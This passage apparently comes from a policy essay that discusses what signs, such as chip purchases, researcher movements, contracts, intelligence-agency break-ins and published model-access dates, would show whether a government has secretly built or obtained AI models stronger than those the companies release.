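Better evidence would be signs of the chips and researchers a secret programme would need. The case for a state-built model would become much stronger if the government bought several hundred thousand advanced chips for a site with no announced purpose, or if dozens of leading researchers left the companies for government posts they couldn't discuss. A single researcher getting a security clearance would mean little, because companies need cleared staff to support the models they already sell.

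Contracts and court records could reveal that a company had trained a model only for an agency. Companies already adapt models for the government, as with Claude Gov, so the important finding would be a government model that beat the company's own best on general tests. If a developer admitted giving an agency an internal model a year before the public got it, that would also contradict the estimated lead of two to four months.

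If intelligence agencies repeatedly broke into systems that experts using Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber had failed to break, outsiders would have some reason to suspect that the agencies had stronger AI. Outsiders would first have to rule out explanations that don't involve AI, such as a bribed insider or a flaw the agency had bought, since the NSA was good at breaking into systems long before it had language models.

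Some findings would suggest the opposite. The administration could publish the framework without the threshold or the test questions, along with the date officials received each model that has since been released. If officials received every model within a few weeks of its release, they could hardly have been using the companies' best internal models for long. Companies could also publish the date their staff first used each model. The European Union, California or Congress could require this, and competitors would learn little from it about a model already on sale.
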